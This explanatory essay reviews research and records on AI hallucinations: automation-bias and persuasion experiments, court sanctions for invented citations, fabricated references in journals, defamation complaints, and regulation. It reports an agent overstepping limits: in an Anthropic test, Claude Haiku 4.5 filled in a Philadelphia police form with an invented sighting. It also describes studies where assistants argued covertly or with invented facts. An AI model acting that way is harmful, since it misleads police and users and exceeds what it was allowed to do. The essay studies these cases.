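The evidence on chatbots' manner is mixed. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin had participants take a difficult quiz with a chatbot's help and concluded that the chatbot's politeness made them less susceptible to its errors. Politeness is different from warmth or chattiness, so this finding needn't conflict with those on the other two traits, but it makes it hard to say that a pleasant chatbot is always more dangerous.

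### Following wrong advice

Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro ran five experiments with 3,132 people, comparing those who had an erring AI assistant with those who had none. Participants answered six hard questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's shirts in *Bend It Like Beckham*. People who received consistently wrong AI advice gave the right answer a third as often as people with no assistant, yet were more than twice as confident, according to PCWPlus' *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek*, a Hungarian news report from July 2026.

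If those who ignored the advice did as well as those who never had any, a drop to a third means that about two-thirds of answers followed the advice. The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let *f* be the share of questions on which people follow the model, *r* the share of its advice that is right, and *b* the share people would get right by themselves. Then

accuracy with the model = *f* × *r* + (1 − *f*) × *b*.

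Following the model's advice raises people's accuracy whenever the model is right more often than they would be alone. In the film quiz the advice was always wrong, so following it could only hurt. If the model were right 80% of the time and people alone were right 30% of the time, following it on two-thirds of the questions would raise their accuracy to 63%.

The increase in confidence is harder to excuse. People who half remember a film know they are guessing and can look up the answer if it matters. They have less reason to check once a chatbot has given them the wrong colour.

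Psychologists call the general tendency *automation bias*, which means relying too much on automated output and discounting evidence against it. It predates chatbots. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of research on AI risks, cites studies of aviation and monitoring tasks in which people missed problems that a system hadn't flagged, or acted on its incorrect advice. Some had overlooked signs of an error, and others assumed that the system's judgement was better than their own. The review also cites evidence of automation bias in medical diagnosis, but says the size and persistence of the bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the outcome.

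One randomised experiment in the review used a task similar to routine office work. Its 2,784 participants annotated material using suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they viewed AI favourably.

The effect of effort suggests that people weigh, at least roughly, the effort of correcting an answer against the benefit. If so, laboratory studies may exaggerate how much people rely on the answers, because a wrong answer in a film quiz has no consequences for the participant. But the lawyers who filed invented citations failed to check even though the stakes were high, and people at work may have less time to check than volunteers in an experiment.

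### What people say about their trust

Surveys cover far more people than experiments do, but they measure what people report about themselves. A survey by the consumer group Which? found that about half of AI users trusted the information they got to a great or reasonable extent. That is a large audience, since at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by February 2026, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

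The survey figure measures stated trust, so it can't take the place of *a*, the share of false statements that readers accept. It also doesn't show that half of users believe whatever a chatbot tells them. Someone can trust an assistant to a reasonable extent and still check its figures, while a self-described sceptic who is short of time may copy an answer. Stated trust is still some evidence, since people with a favourable view of AI corrected fewer errors in the annotation experiment.

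An assistant that gets 95% of someone's questions right deserves a reasonable amount of trust, so trusting it isn't a fault in itself. To show in a survey that people trust it too much, researchers would have to ask how much they trust it on particular kinds of question and compare the replies with its accuracy on them.

### When the model is trying to persuade

The experiments so far concern answers to questions. Studies of models instructed to argue for one side and change people's minds cover a different case, but they are much larger and show what readers respond to.

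In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. Telling a model to pack its replies with facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

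The researchers then assessed the accuracy of 466,769 claims, using a model with web search whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. They classed 81% of the claims as accurate overall. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when it was instructed to use facts and evidence and 78% under other instructions. The table shows how further changes affected persuasion and accuracy, in percentage points.

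| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the reply that a reward model predicts will persuade most (Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| Using GPT-4o's March 2025 version instead of its August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Telling Llama 3.1 405B to use invented information | −0.7, not significant | −2.5 |

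The last row suggests that falsehoods don't persuade better than truths. The models apparently became more persuasive by making more claims, and became less accurate as they did so. In the most persuasive combinations of model and method, they made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, or between six and seven claims. The averages across all conditions were 5.6 claims and 16.0%, or about one inaccurate claim per conversation.

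If the falsehoods are a by-product, a model should be able to persuade while staying accurate. For example, in 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand had GPT-4 Turbo argue with people who believed conspiracy theories. Belief in the theories fell, and the model's claims were largely accurate. Other researchers have shown that AI can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy beliefs, so the benefit depends on what the model is told to argue.

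Models have since been more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation each and competed for a top prize of £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points in text conversations, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. The AI won over 48% of people who initially disagreed, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

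The debaters then spent another eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their past conversations. Their messages became longer and contained more factual claims, but the debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply and began almost instantly, while the debaters had averaged 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers restricted the AI to human speed and length, it tied with the coached debaters.

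This fits the finding that longer explanations made people more confident without improving their judgement. Prior knowledge protected people a little. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more.

Stating an opinion in a survey commits people to nothing, so the researchers also tested behaviour. AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children. However, every comparison was in writing, while debaters and canvassers normally work by speaking.

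### Influence in everyday use

People in these experiments had agreed to a conversation about a set topic, and they read what the model wrote. Persuasion is harder when a user is using the model for something else. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, an assistant covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, with little effect on their political views.

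Users noticed the covert persuasion far less than the overt kind, so suspicion probably doesn't explain the small effect. A likelier reason is that the assistant could argue only when the policy came up, which may have been rare. The earlier study of British adults had already warned that people may not willingly sustain long, demanding political discussions outside a survey.

The result is reassuring about slow political manipulation but less informative about ordinary mistakes. Someone with a settled view of an economic policy has a reason to resist the argument, but probably has no view on how long cooked rice keeps and could act on a single answer.

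A small average effect over eight weeks also doesn't rule out a change in habits over years. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants a month after their conversations with GPT-4o and found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained. They measured how long a belief lasts after one conversation, not whether someone who consults a chatbot every day gradually stops checking its answers or learns from experience which ones to doubt.

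Some studies hint that using AI weakens people's own skills over time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after they began working with it. In another, with 666 participants, heavy users of AI tools scored lower on a questionnaire about their own critical thinking. The first study was about diagnostic support, not asking a chatbot for facts. In the second, people who already disliked checking things may have used AI more.

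Users also learn slowly from experience when errors are rare. A user who asks five questions a day and notices one in five of the wrong answers would notice a mistake about every ten days if the assistant is wrong 10% of the time, and about every hundred days if it is wrong 1% of the time. The more accurate assistant gives the user far fewer false answers but also much less reason to keep checking, which is the danger OpenAI described in 2023. The review reports that early experiences with a system strongly shape how people use it later, so someone who starts with a very accurate assistant may never form the habit of checking. Few researchers have followed users for long enough to find out whether this happens.

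## Recorded harms and the response of courts and regulators

Court judgments, retraction notices and official complaints record what happened when people relied on false answers for something important. Like other case reports, they show that a harm can occur, and usually how it came about, but not how common it is.

### Invented cases in court

The first well-known case of invented precedents is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a passenger sued an airline over an injury. His lawyers' research subscription gave them little access to federal cases, so they used ChatGPT, and their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the citations, his lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. According to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's online database of court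 decisions, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 on 22 June 2023 and made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. Castel found that they had acted in bad faith, largely because of what they did after the citations were first questioned.

The lawyers in this case filed the brief on 1 March 2023, two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4. The invented citations must therefore have come from an earlier model, though people often link the case with GPT-4.

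There were similar cases before *Mata*. In April 2023, Brazil's highest electoral court fined a lawyer 2,604 reais for a filing that included a fable co-written with ChatGPT. In May, an appeal court in Western Australia dismissed the appeal of a self-represented man who had cited fictitious authorities, perhaps with help from a similar program. *Mata* became the landmark case, and people still quote Castel's remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", for example in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

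### What the database counts

Charlotin, a French legal researcher, started the database in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations in court were a problem. By 23 November 2026 he had found 2,334 cases from dozens of countries (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). About two-thirds are American, partly because American court records are easier to obtain. A separate British list, kept by a barrister, reached 100 confirmed or suspected cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

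Charlotin includes a decision if the court discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found, or implied, that someone had relied on hallucinated material. He generally leaves out mere allegations, with some exceptions that he calls a judgement call. An entry therefore doesn't always prove that AI was to blame. Spain's Constitutional Court, for example, reprimanded a lawyer over 19 invented citations and referred the matter to the Barcelona bar. Charlotin notes that the lawyer blamed a database, without evidence, and that the court thought the source of the citations irrelevant because lawyers must check what they submit.

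Some entries record only a warning, not a punishment. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 American entries in the database on 12 October 2026. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of them and lawyers for 587. Of the lawyers' cases, 116 (20%) led to a professional sanction and 158 (27%) to a payment; the median payment was $3,000. Courts have been much harsher in some cases, particularly when lawyers were slow to admit the problem.

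| Case | Date | Consequence | Conduct after the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *People v. Crabill*, Colorado | November 2023 | Suspension for a year and a day, with 90 days served | Did not alert the court and blamed an intern |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Oregon | December 2025 and March 2026 | $110,204.38 in total | Deleted the fake cases but kept the claims they supported |
| *Fletcher v. Experian*, Fifth Circuit | February 2026 | $2,500 | Was not forthcoming with the court |
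| *Lnu v. Blanche*, Ninth Circuit | June 2026 | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from that court | Did not disclose the use of AI when correcting the filing |

Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge in Massachusetts removed a Californian lawyer from a case after finding fictitious citations in three filings, and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. By June 2026, AFP was reporting that courts were cracking down on error-strewn briefs written with AI (Digital Journal, *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026).

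The model responsible is usually unknown. Vaquill found a named tool in 117 of the 587 lawyers' cases. About half of those involved ChatGPT or a GPT model, and most entries don't say which version. At least 30 involved products sold specifically to lawyers. The database doesn't show how many lawyers used each tool without incident, so ChatGPT's share may reflect its popularity more than its error rate.

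Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 American cases up to October 2025 and found that 90% of the firms were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. Small firms may check less because they have fewer staff. But they also make up a large part of the profession, and big firms may catch the same mistakes before filing, so the figure alone doesn't show that lawyers at small firms are more likely to make them.

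### Why a count of cases isn't an error rate

Suppose people make *N* court filings with the help of AI. Let *e* be the share that contain invented material at first, *m* the share of those in which the person fails to remove it, and *d* the share of the remaining ones that a court notices and writes about. Then

recorded cases = *N* × *e* × *m* × *d*.

With a million filings, 1,000 recorded cases could mean that *e* is 1%, *m* is 50% and *d* is 20%, or that *e* is 10%, *m* is 20% and *d* is 5%. The model is ten times less reliable in the second situation, but the database would contain the same number of cases.

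Charlotin thinks hallucinations in court are not a major problem, because there aren't that many cases "all things considered". That is a fair reading of the recorded cases, but the count would also be low if courts missed most hallucinations.

The trend is a little more informative than the total. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by 23 November, but five weeks remained and recent decisions take time to reach the database. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better models and tools. Lawyers are probably also using AI more, in which case recorded cases per use fell faster than the raw count. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law students and graduates working at firms over the summer said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If use grew by 10% between the first and third quarters,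 recorded cases per use fell by about 26%, compared with 19% for the raw count.

However, *d* may have fallen too. Anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a case exists, but finding that a real case has been misdescribed requires reading it. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which the opposing side complained of fabricated quotations. The next day, the lawyers responsible filed a corrected brief that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. If newer models invent fewer cases but still misstate real ones, the database will understate the remaining errors.

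Invented evidence can also be harder to spot than invented law, because a judge can check testimony only against the record of that trial. In a New Mexico murder appeal, ChatGPT made up police testimony, and the state's highest court fined the lawyer who had submitted it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

Courts are an unusually good place to catch errors because the opposing side has a reason to check every line. A patient or investor who asks a chatbot a private question has no opponent to check the answer. Recorded cases therefore over-represent lawyers and easily checked fabrications, and under-represent private users and plausible mistakes.

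Errors sometimes spread beyond the case they start in. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes an invented case that entered two legal databases as searchable text because a court opinion had reproduced it. After a librarian complained, the publishers replaced the text with an image and a disclaimer. Simon and colleagues saw no clear way for an honest user's mistake to spread and do significant damage. A court opinion is one possible way, though in this instance the publishers acted within days.

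### A government report and its footnotes

The consultancy Deloitte wrote a report for the Australian government on the system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The report, dated 4 July 2025, cost A$440,000 (about US$290,000). *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) identifies three nonexistent academic references and an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. Some of the false references credited real professors at the University of Sydney and Lund University in Sweden with reports they had not written.

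Neither Deloitte's review process nor the department caught the errors. An academic who studied welfare noticed them and told a journalist. When the journalist's enquiry reached the department, its deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, demanded an explanation from Deloitte by the end of the day. The department then replaced the report. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025) refers to "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes", while Tadros and Karp counted more than a dozen deletions and a rewritten reference list.

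The new version disclosed that Deloitte had used a tool based on GPT-4o (Malay Mail, 2025). This is one of the few well-known cases in which the model has been publicly identified. The disclosure covered part of the work and didn't attribute particular errors to the model, although GPT-4o made the same kind of error, inventing references to real academics, in the psychologists' test at Deakin University.

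Deloitte agreed to a partial refund (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that staff had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes", but maintained that the substance of the report and its recommendations were unaffected. That may be true, in which case nobody lost benefits because of the false references. But the defence is awkward, because it implies that those references never supported the report's conclusions.

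Such mistakes continued despite the publicity. In June 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI* (Hale, 2026) reported that KPMG, another large consultancy, had published a report on AI that was full of hallucinations.

### Invented references in published research

Researchers have measured false references in the scientific literature much more systematically than errors in court filings, because they can check millions of reference lists automatically. The best-known audit appeared in *The Lancet* in May 2026. In *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, 林 (2026) interviewed Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, who led the audit. Topaz had started the work after a chatbot added a false reference to one of his own articles. He missed it when he checked the references, but a journal editor caught it.

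Topaz's team examined about 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers with more than 125 million references. They found that the rate of fabricated references rose more than twelvefold, from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 per 10,000 in early 2026. Fabricated references are still rare. The 2026 rate is one for every 176 papers, or about one in 9,000 references, given about 50 references per paper.

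Fabricated references were more common in review articles, which is worrying because doctors use these articles when they write treatment guidelines. Review articles had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers over the whole period, compared with 10.6 for other articles. In one surgical paper, 18 of the 30 references that the team checked were fabricated. At the time of the audit, journals had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the affected papers, and other papers were still citing some of them.

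Topaz says the study shows the increase but not its cause. The sharp rise began in mid-2024, which fits the spread of chatbots, since biomedical papers typically take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication. Paper mills, which sell fake research, may also have contributed, whether or not they used AI.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) used a different method on 111 million references. Even before chatbots, some references matched no known work because of typing errors or gaps in the databases. The researchers took that earlier share as a baseline and counted only the excess. For example, if 3.0% of references were unmatched before chatbots and 3.2% afterwards, the excess would be 2,000 per million references. This gave an estimate of 146,932 invented citations in 2025.

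If all of those were among the audited references, they amount to at least one in 760, more than ten times the rate that Topaz's figures imply for early 2026. The two studies covered different collections, and Topaz's team had to identify fabrications one by one, so it probably missed many. The excess method may overcount, because it attributes every unusual increase in unmatched references to AI, including any caused by authors citing more obscure material. The true rate could well lie between the two.

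AI research conferences have the same problem. GPTZero, which sells tools for detecting AI text, scanned 4,841 papers accepted by the 2025 NeurIPS conference and found 100 invented citations in 53 of them, or 1.1% of the papers. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that three to five expert reviewers had read each paper. For *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe checked all the papers from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 contained at least one invented reference, and half of those came from the most recent meeting.

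The numbers are smaller in other fields. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) identified 30 invented references in 14 papers on computing education, out of 464 suspicious ones checked by hand. At the field's largest conference, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. Some of the references were partly real. One had the title and venue of an actual paper but the wrong authors throughout, so a search for the title would have found that paper.

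These counts mostly don't record which model was used, but some retraction notices identify the tool. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) reports that *PNAS* retracted a commentary in July 2026 after its authors used Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of article identification numbers into formatted references. The authors had real sources, but most of the dozen or so references in the published version could not be found in public databases. In May, the *Journal of Medical Ethics* had retracted a paper with invented references whose only author was an American high-school student. The journal also found signs that someone had manipulated the peer review.

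In late November, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) linked to an item suggesting that hallucinated references may be "a thing of the past". Models that search for sources and journals that check references automatically make this plausible. But publication is slow, so papers that appeared in early 2026 mostly reflect the tools of 2025, and any improvement will take months to show up in the literature.

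### False accusations

In May 2023, a journalist gave ChatGPT a link to a lawsuit and asked for a summary. The chatbot first replied that it couldn't open the link, then produced a summary in which Mark Walters, an American radio host, was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. His defamation suit against OpenAI, filed in the state of Georgia, became the first prominent case of its kind.

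Walters lost his case against OpenAI in May 2025. The judge gave three main reasons. First, a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, because ChatGPT had given warnings and he had the real complaint in front of him. Second, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault to the degree the law requires. Third, Walters had suffered no damage, because the journalist soon established that the claim was false and never published it.

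The decision doesn't settle what would happen if an employer believed a similar answer and turned down an applicant. The journalist was unusually well placed to spot the error, unlike the readers in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, who accepted most of the wrong answers they saw. A rejected applicant would also struggle to find out why, which is another way harms go unrecorded.

European complainants have used data-protection law instead, which doesn't require proof that anyone believed the falsehood. In April 2024, the Austrian privacy group noyb complained on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. OpenAI had said that it could block answers about the person but could not correct the date. Kalai and colleagues used this kind of error, a wrong birthday, as an example in their theory. The case also shows why a right to correction is hard to apply to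 a language model, which has no single parameter holding the date that a company could edit like a row in a database.

A second, far more serious complaint followed in March 2025, after ChatGPT told a Norwegian man that he had murdered two of his sons and gone to prison for 21 years. It mixed this with correct details, including the number and sex of his children and his home town. ChatGPT later gained web search and stopped repeating the story, but noyb argued that the false data might remain in the model. The Austrian authority passed the earlier complaint to Ireland's regulator, which said in March 2025, eleven months after noyb filed the complaint, that it was still dealing with it.

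### Wrong advice

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* concerned a small refund. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could still apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued. The reply linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after the trip. Air Canada refused the refund and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

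A tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's defence in February 2024. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that a customer had no reason to think one part of the website was more reliable than another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. The model behind the chatbot is unknown, and it may not have been a large language model, since the conversation took place around the time of ChatGPT's launch. The principle would apply either way, although this small-claims tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts.

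Doctors in Seattle described a much more serious outcome in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* in August 2025. After consulting ChatGPT, a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride from his diet replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months. Bromide is poisonous in large amounts. The man became paranoid, began to hallucinate and spent three weeks in hospital.

The doctors never saw his conversation, but from the dates they thought he had used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. When they asked GPT-3.5 what could replace chloride, the reply included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so the reply may have contained no false statement. If the man received a similar reply, his case is a medical example of an underspecified request, and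 checking only the facts would have missed the danger.

It is also a single case that the doctors reconstructed afterwards, and other doctors may never trace a patient's symptoms to a chatbot.

### A false tip to the police

In the cases so far, a person passed on the false material or acted on it, but an AI agent can deliver it directly. On 18 July 2026, during an automated test at Anthropic, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a website where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings.

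Anthropic had told its Claude model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit filling in forms. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page contained no description of a suspect.

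The tip did little damage. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found it marked as spam in the website's records and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. They first learned of it from Anthropic, on 7 October according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. That was 81 days after the submission, and the police called the delay "unacceptable".

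Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact of this and similar incidents as minimal. The company notified the agencies involved, switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked, and began changing its training. Nobody had intended to mislead the police. The public learned of the tip only because Anthropic, which had caused it, investigated and reported it.

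### Who has a duty to be accurate

Lawyers have the clearest duty to check AI output. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing, including people who represent themselves, certifies after a reasonable inquiry that the claims are supported by existing law or a serious argument for changing it. The American Bar Association added in Formal Opinion 512 (2024) that the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task, and that managers of law firms must set clear policies on AI. Lawyers can't shift the responsibility to the software. In April 2026, when a lawyer blamed an AI product made for lawyers, a federal appeals court replied that the risk remains even with tools from trusted providers. In England, the High Court warned in June 2025 that citing nonexistent cases could lead to contempt proceedings.

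People who must check AI output in their court filings don't always have to disclose that they used AI. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a rule requiring filers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. It decided against the rule, according to eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026). Other courts and individual judges require disclosure.

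The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, to keep that data accurate and take every reasonable step to correct or erase what is wrong. For ChatGPT's answers about people, the controller is normally OpenAI. A taskforce of European regulators concluded in May 2024 that warning users about possible errors helps with transparency but is not enough to satisfy the accuracy principle. The GDPR covers only information about people, such as a date of birth, so it does not apply when ChatGPT gives a wrong drug dose.

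The EU's AI Act has a wider scope but imposes accuracy duties only on *high-risk* systems, such as those intended to help judges research the law or employers choose staff. Providers must give these systems an appropriate level of accuracy and state that level in the instructions. This duty was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU moved to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for most listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A general-purpose chatbot is not high-risk merely because somebody asks it a legal question. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to document them and publish a summary of their training data, but they have no duty to make ordinary answers true.

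The Act's disclosure duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system. Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must label it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A consultancy in Deloitte's position could avoid the label by reviewing the text properly, which Deloitte admitted it had not done.

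| Rule | Who is liable | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|
| US Rule 11 and professional rules | The person who signs, and often the law firm | Fines and costs; for lawyers, also suspension |
| GDPR accuracy duty | The controller | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover; compensation |
| AI Act, accuracy of high-risk systems | The provider | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
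| AI Act, disclosure of a chatbot | The provider | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| AI Act, labelling of published text | The organisation that uses the AI | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

(For large companies, the higher of the two amounts is the limit.)

Together, these rules fall well short of the general duty to minimise careless speech that Wachter and colleagues propose. Someone who loses money or health because of an ordinary chatbot answer must usually rely on older law, such as negligence or consumer protection, as Moffatt did. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will help some of them by treating software as a product and making manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss.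 A European poisoned after following a chatbot's advice might have a claim under the directive if a court accepted that the answer made the software defective, but a traveller who paid too much for a ticket would not.

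## Trials of remedies

Most legal duties matter only after someone has relied on a false answer. Developers and researchers have tried to make models write fewer false answers, withhold doubtful answers, or help readers catch the remaining errors. Each remedy has drawbacks, usually fewer correct answers, more computing or more work for the reader.

### Giving the model documents

An assistant with retrieval searches a collection of documents, adds the most relevant passages to the prompt and writes its answer. Copying a date from a passage is much easier than recalling it, because the passage makes the right date by far the most probable continuation. But the model can still contradict the passages, because they only change the probabilities.

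Legal publishers have promoted retrieval heavily, and LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested that claim with 202 legal questions, which they registered before the test and ran between March and May 2024. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete. The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

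| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | 17% | 47% |

GPT-4 Turbo, working without documents, hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). All three legal tools hallucinated less often, but Ask Practical Law AI did so mainly because it did not fully answer most questions. The comparison also somewhat favors the legal tools, because the researchers told GPT-4 Turbo not to hedge unless absolutely necessary.

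Retrieval failed in three ways. Sometimes the search found the wrong source. Asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated concept. Sometimes the model misread the right source, as when Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court decision for the opposite of what the court had held. And when there was nothing to find, the model sometimes answered anyway. Asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI offered a real case that another judge had decided.

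The most common failure differed between the tools. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers, and reasoning errors contributed to 28%. For Westlaw, the figures were 20% and 61%. A better search engine would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw.

An apparent safeguard in Westlaw's tool may have made some false statements harder to check. The tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after writing the text and left out any cases that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. If so, it kept the claims most likely to be false but omitted the citations readers needed to check them.

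The questions were deliberately difficult, so these rates don't represent ordinary legal work. They are also old, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the study seems to have tested earlier versions of the products. Two later trials that LLRX summarises are more encouraging. In one, Schwarcz and colleagues randomly assigned 127 law students to different tools. Those who used Vincent AI, a legal tool with retrieval, worked much faster than students without AI and produced about as many hallucinations. Those who used OpenAI's o1-preview without retrieval wrote better analysis but introduced hallucinations.

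The other trial, run by the testing company Vals AI in July 2025, compared ChatGPT using web search with three smaller legal products and human lawyers. ChatGPT was 80% accurate, the legal products 78% to 81%, and the lawyers 69%. Premise 1 requires this comparison between assistants and humans, and the assistants did better, at least on the questions Vals chose.

### Search on newer models

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured how much search helps models released in late 2025. Its 950 opening questions covered law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and a second model asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. The models had to cite a source for every factual claim. An AI judge then looked up the sources and checked whether they existed and supported the claims.

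| Model | Average hallucination rate | Research questions: faulty reference | Research questions: claim not supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 30.2% | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | 53.8% | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) with search | 38.2% | 6.4% | 51.6% |

The rates are shares of individual claims, except in programming, where they are shares of whole replies. A claim counted as hallucinated if its source didn't support it, even if it was true.

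Search removed most of the faulty references but far fewer of the unsupported claims. One reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results, so a model may have a paper's title but still have to guess its details. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often than Claude did, and Claude cited more encyclopedias. Fan and colleagues think this probably explains the gap between their scores, so GPT-5.2 may have scored worse partly because it chose better sources that were harder to read.

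Search did not lower error rates everywhere. With search, GPT-5.2's error rate on legal questions rose from 33.5% to 35.6%, and Claude's on programming rose from 25.7% to 29.0%. Between 3% and 20% of the faulty references in a model's first reply appeared again later in the conversation.

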